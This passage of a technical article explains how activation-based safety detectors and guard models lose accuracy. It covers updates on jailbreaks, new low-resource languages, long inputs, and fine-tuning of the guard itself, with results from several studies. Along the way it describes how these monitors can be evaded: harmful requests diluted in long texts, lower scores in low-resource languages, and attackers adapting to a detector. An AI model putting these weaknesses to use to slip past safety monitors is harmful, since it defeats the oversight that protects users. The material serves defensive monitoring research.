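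F1 on the ordinary prompts, measured to check for forgetting, stayed within 0.4 percentage points of its starting value and ended at about 85%. Full fine-tuning, which updates all of the guard's weights, gave 80%. Two thirds of the ordinary prompts are unsafe, so a guard that blocked everything would also have an F1 of 80% for the unsafe class. Full fine-tuning used only unsafe examples and blocked every jailbreak, so it may have taught the guard to block everything. The 85% is only about five points above this baseline.

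Yang and colleagues also updated one guard on all ten attack methods in sequence. The guard blocked every test prompt from each method, and they conclude that it retains what it learned about earlier attacks. But they tested each method right after updating the guard on it, so the result can't show whether later updates erased what the guard had learned.

The experiments also used only jailbreaks that the guard had correctly flagged, all labelled unsafe. In live traffic, if 1 prompt in 1,000 is a jailbreak and 3.5% of harmless prompts look unfamiliar, about 97% of the flagged prompts would be harmless. Treating them all as unsafe would train the guard to block unusual but harmless prompts. People would have to check the labels first, which would bring back much of the delay that automation was meant to remove. Every update also changes the guard's activations, so the engineer has to recompute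 the means and covariance used to calculate the distance.

### New languages and longer texts

The inputs can change while the mix of harms stays the same, for example when a service opens in a new country or its users start pasting in long documents. Safe and unsafe activations can then shift together.

Suppose the second number is lower by 1 for all requests in a new language, safe or unsafe. Safe requests now average (0, −1) and class A averages (3, 1), so all scores fall by 6. Recall drops to 59%, as it did when only class A moved, but the false-positive rate also falls, from 13% to 2%. Lowering the threshold by 6 restores both rates. An operator would see the change only by tracking false alarms separately for each language, since a language with few requests hardly affects the overall rate.

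*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models refused 88% of harmful prompts in ten languages with plenty of text on the web, such as English and Japanese, but only 44% in six languages with little, such as Swahili and Khmer. A mean-difference direction computed from the ten well-resourced languages still separated harmful from harmless prompts in the other six, with an AUROC above 0.85 in most languages, including several where the model rarely refused. However, harmful prompts scored lower in the six languages, so a threshold set on the well-resourced languages was often wrong for them.

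One or two labelled examples per class in the new language were often enough to improve the threshold. With so few examples, adjusting the threshold usually worked better than estimating a new direction for that language, because it meant estimating one number instead of thousands.

Aziz and colleagues also built a ten-dimensional detector. They computed one harm direction for each well-resourced language, used singular value decomposition to find the ten-dimensional space that contains them all, and trained a logistic regression on the ten resulting scores. They used examples from the new language both in training and in setting the threshold.

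Calibrating on one of the six languages often helped with the others, but this depended on the model. The table gives the average F1 for the calibrated language and for the other five.

| Model | Same language | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.912 | 0.908 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.843 | 0.792 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.804 | 0.628 |

The ten dimensions helped Llama on two benchmarks from other sources. After a single calibration example, its balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on harmful and harmless prompts) rose from 0.65 to 0.77 on one benchmark and from 0.56 to 0.71 on the other. For Gemma and Qwen, the single direction with one calibration example did best. The extra dimensions are therefore worth trying, but they may not help.

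A few examples can correct a large shift in scores, but they can't establish a low false-positive rate. The main comparison used at most 32 harmless prompts in a new language, and a threshold that flags none of those 32 could still flag several per cent of real traffic. An operator who needs a 1% rate has to collect at least several hundred harmless prompts in that language, which are much easier to get than harmful ones.

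Longer inputs can cause errors that changing the threshold can't fix. If a tenth of a text's tokens belong to a class A request and the rest are harmless, averaging over tokens moves the text's activation to about (0.3, 0.2), close to the safe average. Kramár and colleagues dealt with long inputs by changing how the probe combines tokens. They also tested multi-turn conversations, and report that pairing probes with a prompted language model gave the best accuracy with little compute. Inputs can also change because attackers learn how a detector responds and adapt their requests to it.

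### When the model itself changes

A model update can make the detector much less accurate even if the classes remain as separable as before. Suppose an update swaps the two numbers in the example, so that class A now averages (2, 3) and the second number is the noisy one. The best possible separation is still 2.24, but the old score and threshold now flag 34% of safe requests and 76% of class A. If the operator raises the threshold to bring the false-positive rate back to 13%, recall falls to 50%, whereas a refitted detector would again catch 87%.

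Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, measured how ordinary fine-tuning changes the activations of three guard models. They trained each on 2,000 harmless Alpaca instructions, as a company might when adapting a guard to its own field. They then compared activations for harmful and harmless prompts before and after, using four measures:

- **Class distance** is the distance between the average harmful and harmless activations.
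- **Fisher score** divides that distance by the spread within the classes.
- **CKA** (centred kernel alignment) compares how the prompts are arranged relative to each other, and is 1 if the arrangement is unchanged, even if the whole set has rotated.
- **Cosine similarity** compares each prompt's activation with its earlier one directly.

| | Granite Guardian, 2B | Llama Guard 3, 8B | WildGuard, 7B |
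|---|---|---|---|
| Class distance | 12.19 → 0.00 | 12.34 → 9.97 | 11.03 → 7.94 |
| Fisher score | 0.68 → 0.00 | 0.62 → 0.47 | 0.97 → 1.01 |
| CKA with the original | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Cosine similarity with the original | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Harmful prompts refused | 85% → 0% | 5% → 15% | 35% → 5% |

The results for Llama Guard and WildGuard are the most useful for maintaining a projection. Their CKA of 0.83 means that the prompts kept most of their relative arrangement, but the low cosine similarities mean that individual activations now point in very different directions. A projection fitted before the update would probably give meaningless scores, while one refitted afterwards could still work. This is an inference, because Hossain and colleagues didn't test an old detector on the new activations. Judging by its title, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models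 despite Rotation* reports a more favourable outcome for another kind of update, so the old detector is worth testing before it is discarded.

The Granite Guardian result needs more caution, because a failed training run or a numerical error could also produce a class distance of exactly zero. A distance of zero means that harmful and harmless prompts have the same average activation, and the guard's outputs no longer matched either a refusal or a harmful answer. Hossain and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that specialised guards store safety information in a few fragile directions.

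The refusal rates are weak evidence for all three models. They come from a keyword search of outputs on 20 harmful prompts, but guard models normally output a verdict instead of a refusal. Before fine-tuning, 90% of Llama Guard's outputs counted as ambiguous. Its refusal rate rose after fine-tuning, which contradicts the claim that fine-tuning degraded all three guards.

In a larger test of WildGuard, using four benchmarks and another model as judge, the share of successful attacks rose from 9.2% to 17.1% after fine-tuning. WildGuard's Fisher score had risen slightly, so a good Fisher score doesn't guarantee that the guard still works. Adding a penalty during fine-tuning that discourages movement along 32 safety-related directions reduced the share of successful attacks to 3.6%, below the original model's. A developer who controls the fine-tuning could use such a penalty to keep the activations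 more stable, but the cosine similarities hardly improved, reaching 0.21 for Llama Guard and 0.31 for WildGuard, so an old projection would still need refitting.

Refitting is quick if the engineer has kept the labelled prompts. The engineer runs them through the new model once, recomputes the means, covariance and threshold, and checks again which layers work best. Chrabąszcz and colleagues refitted MLPM to successive versions of OLMo2-7B, and average F1 was 80.0 for the base model and between 89.6 and 90.2 for the three versions with further training. Streaming LDA can work without old data, but this is of limited use for language models because its stored means and covariance describe one version of the model, and the engineer needs the original prompts to recompute them for the next.
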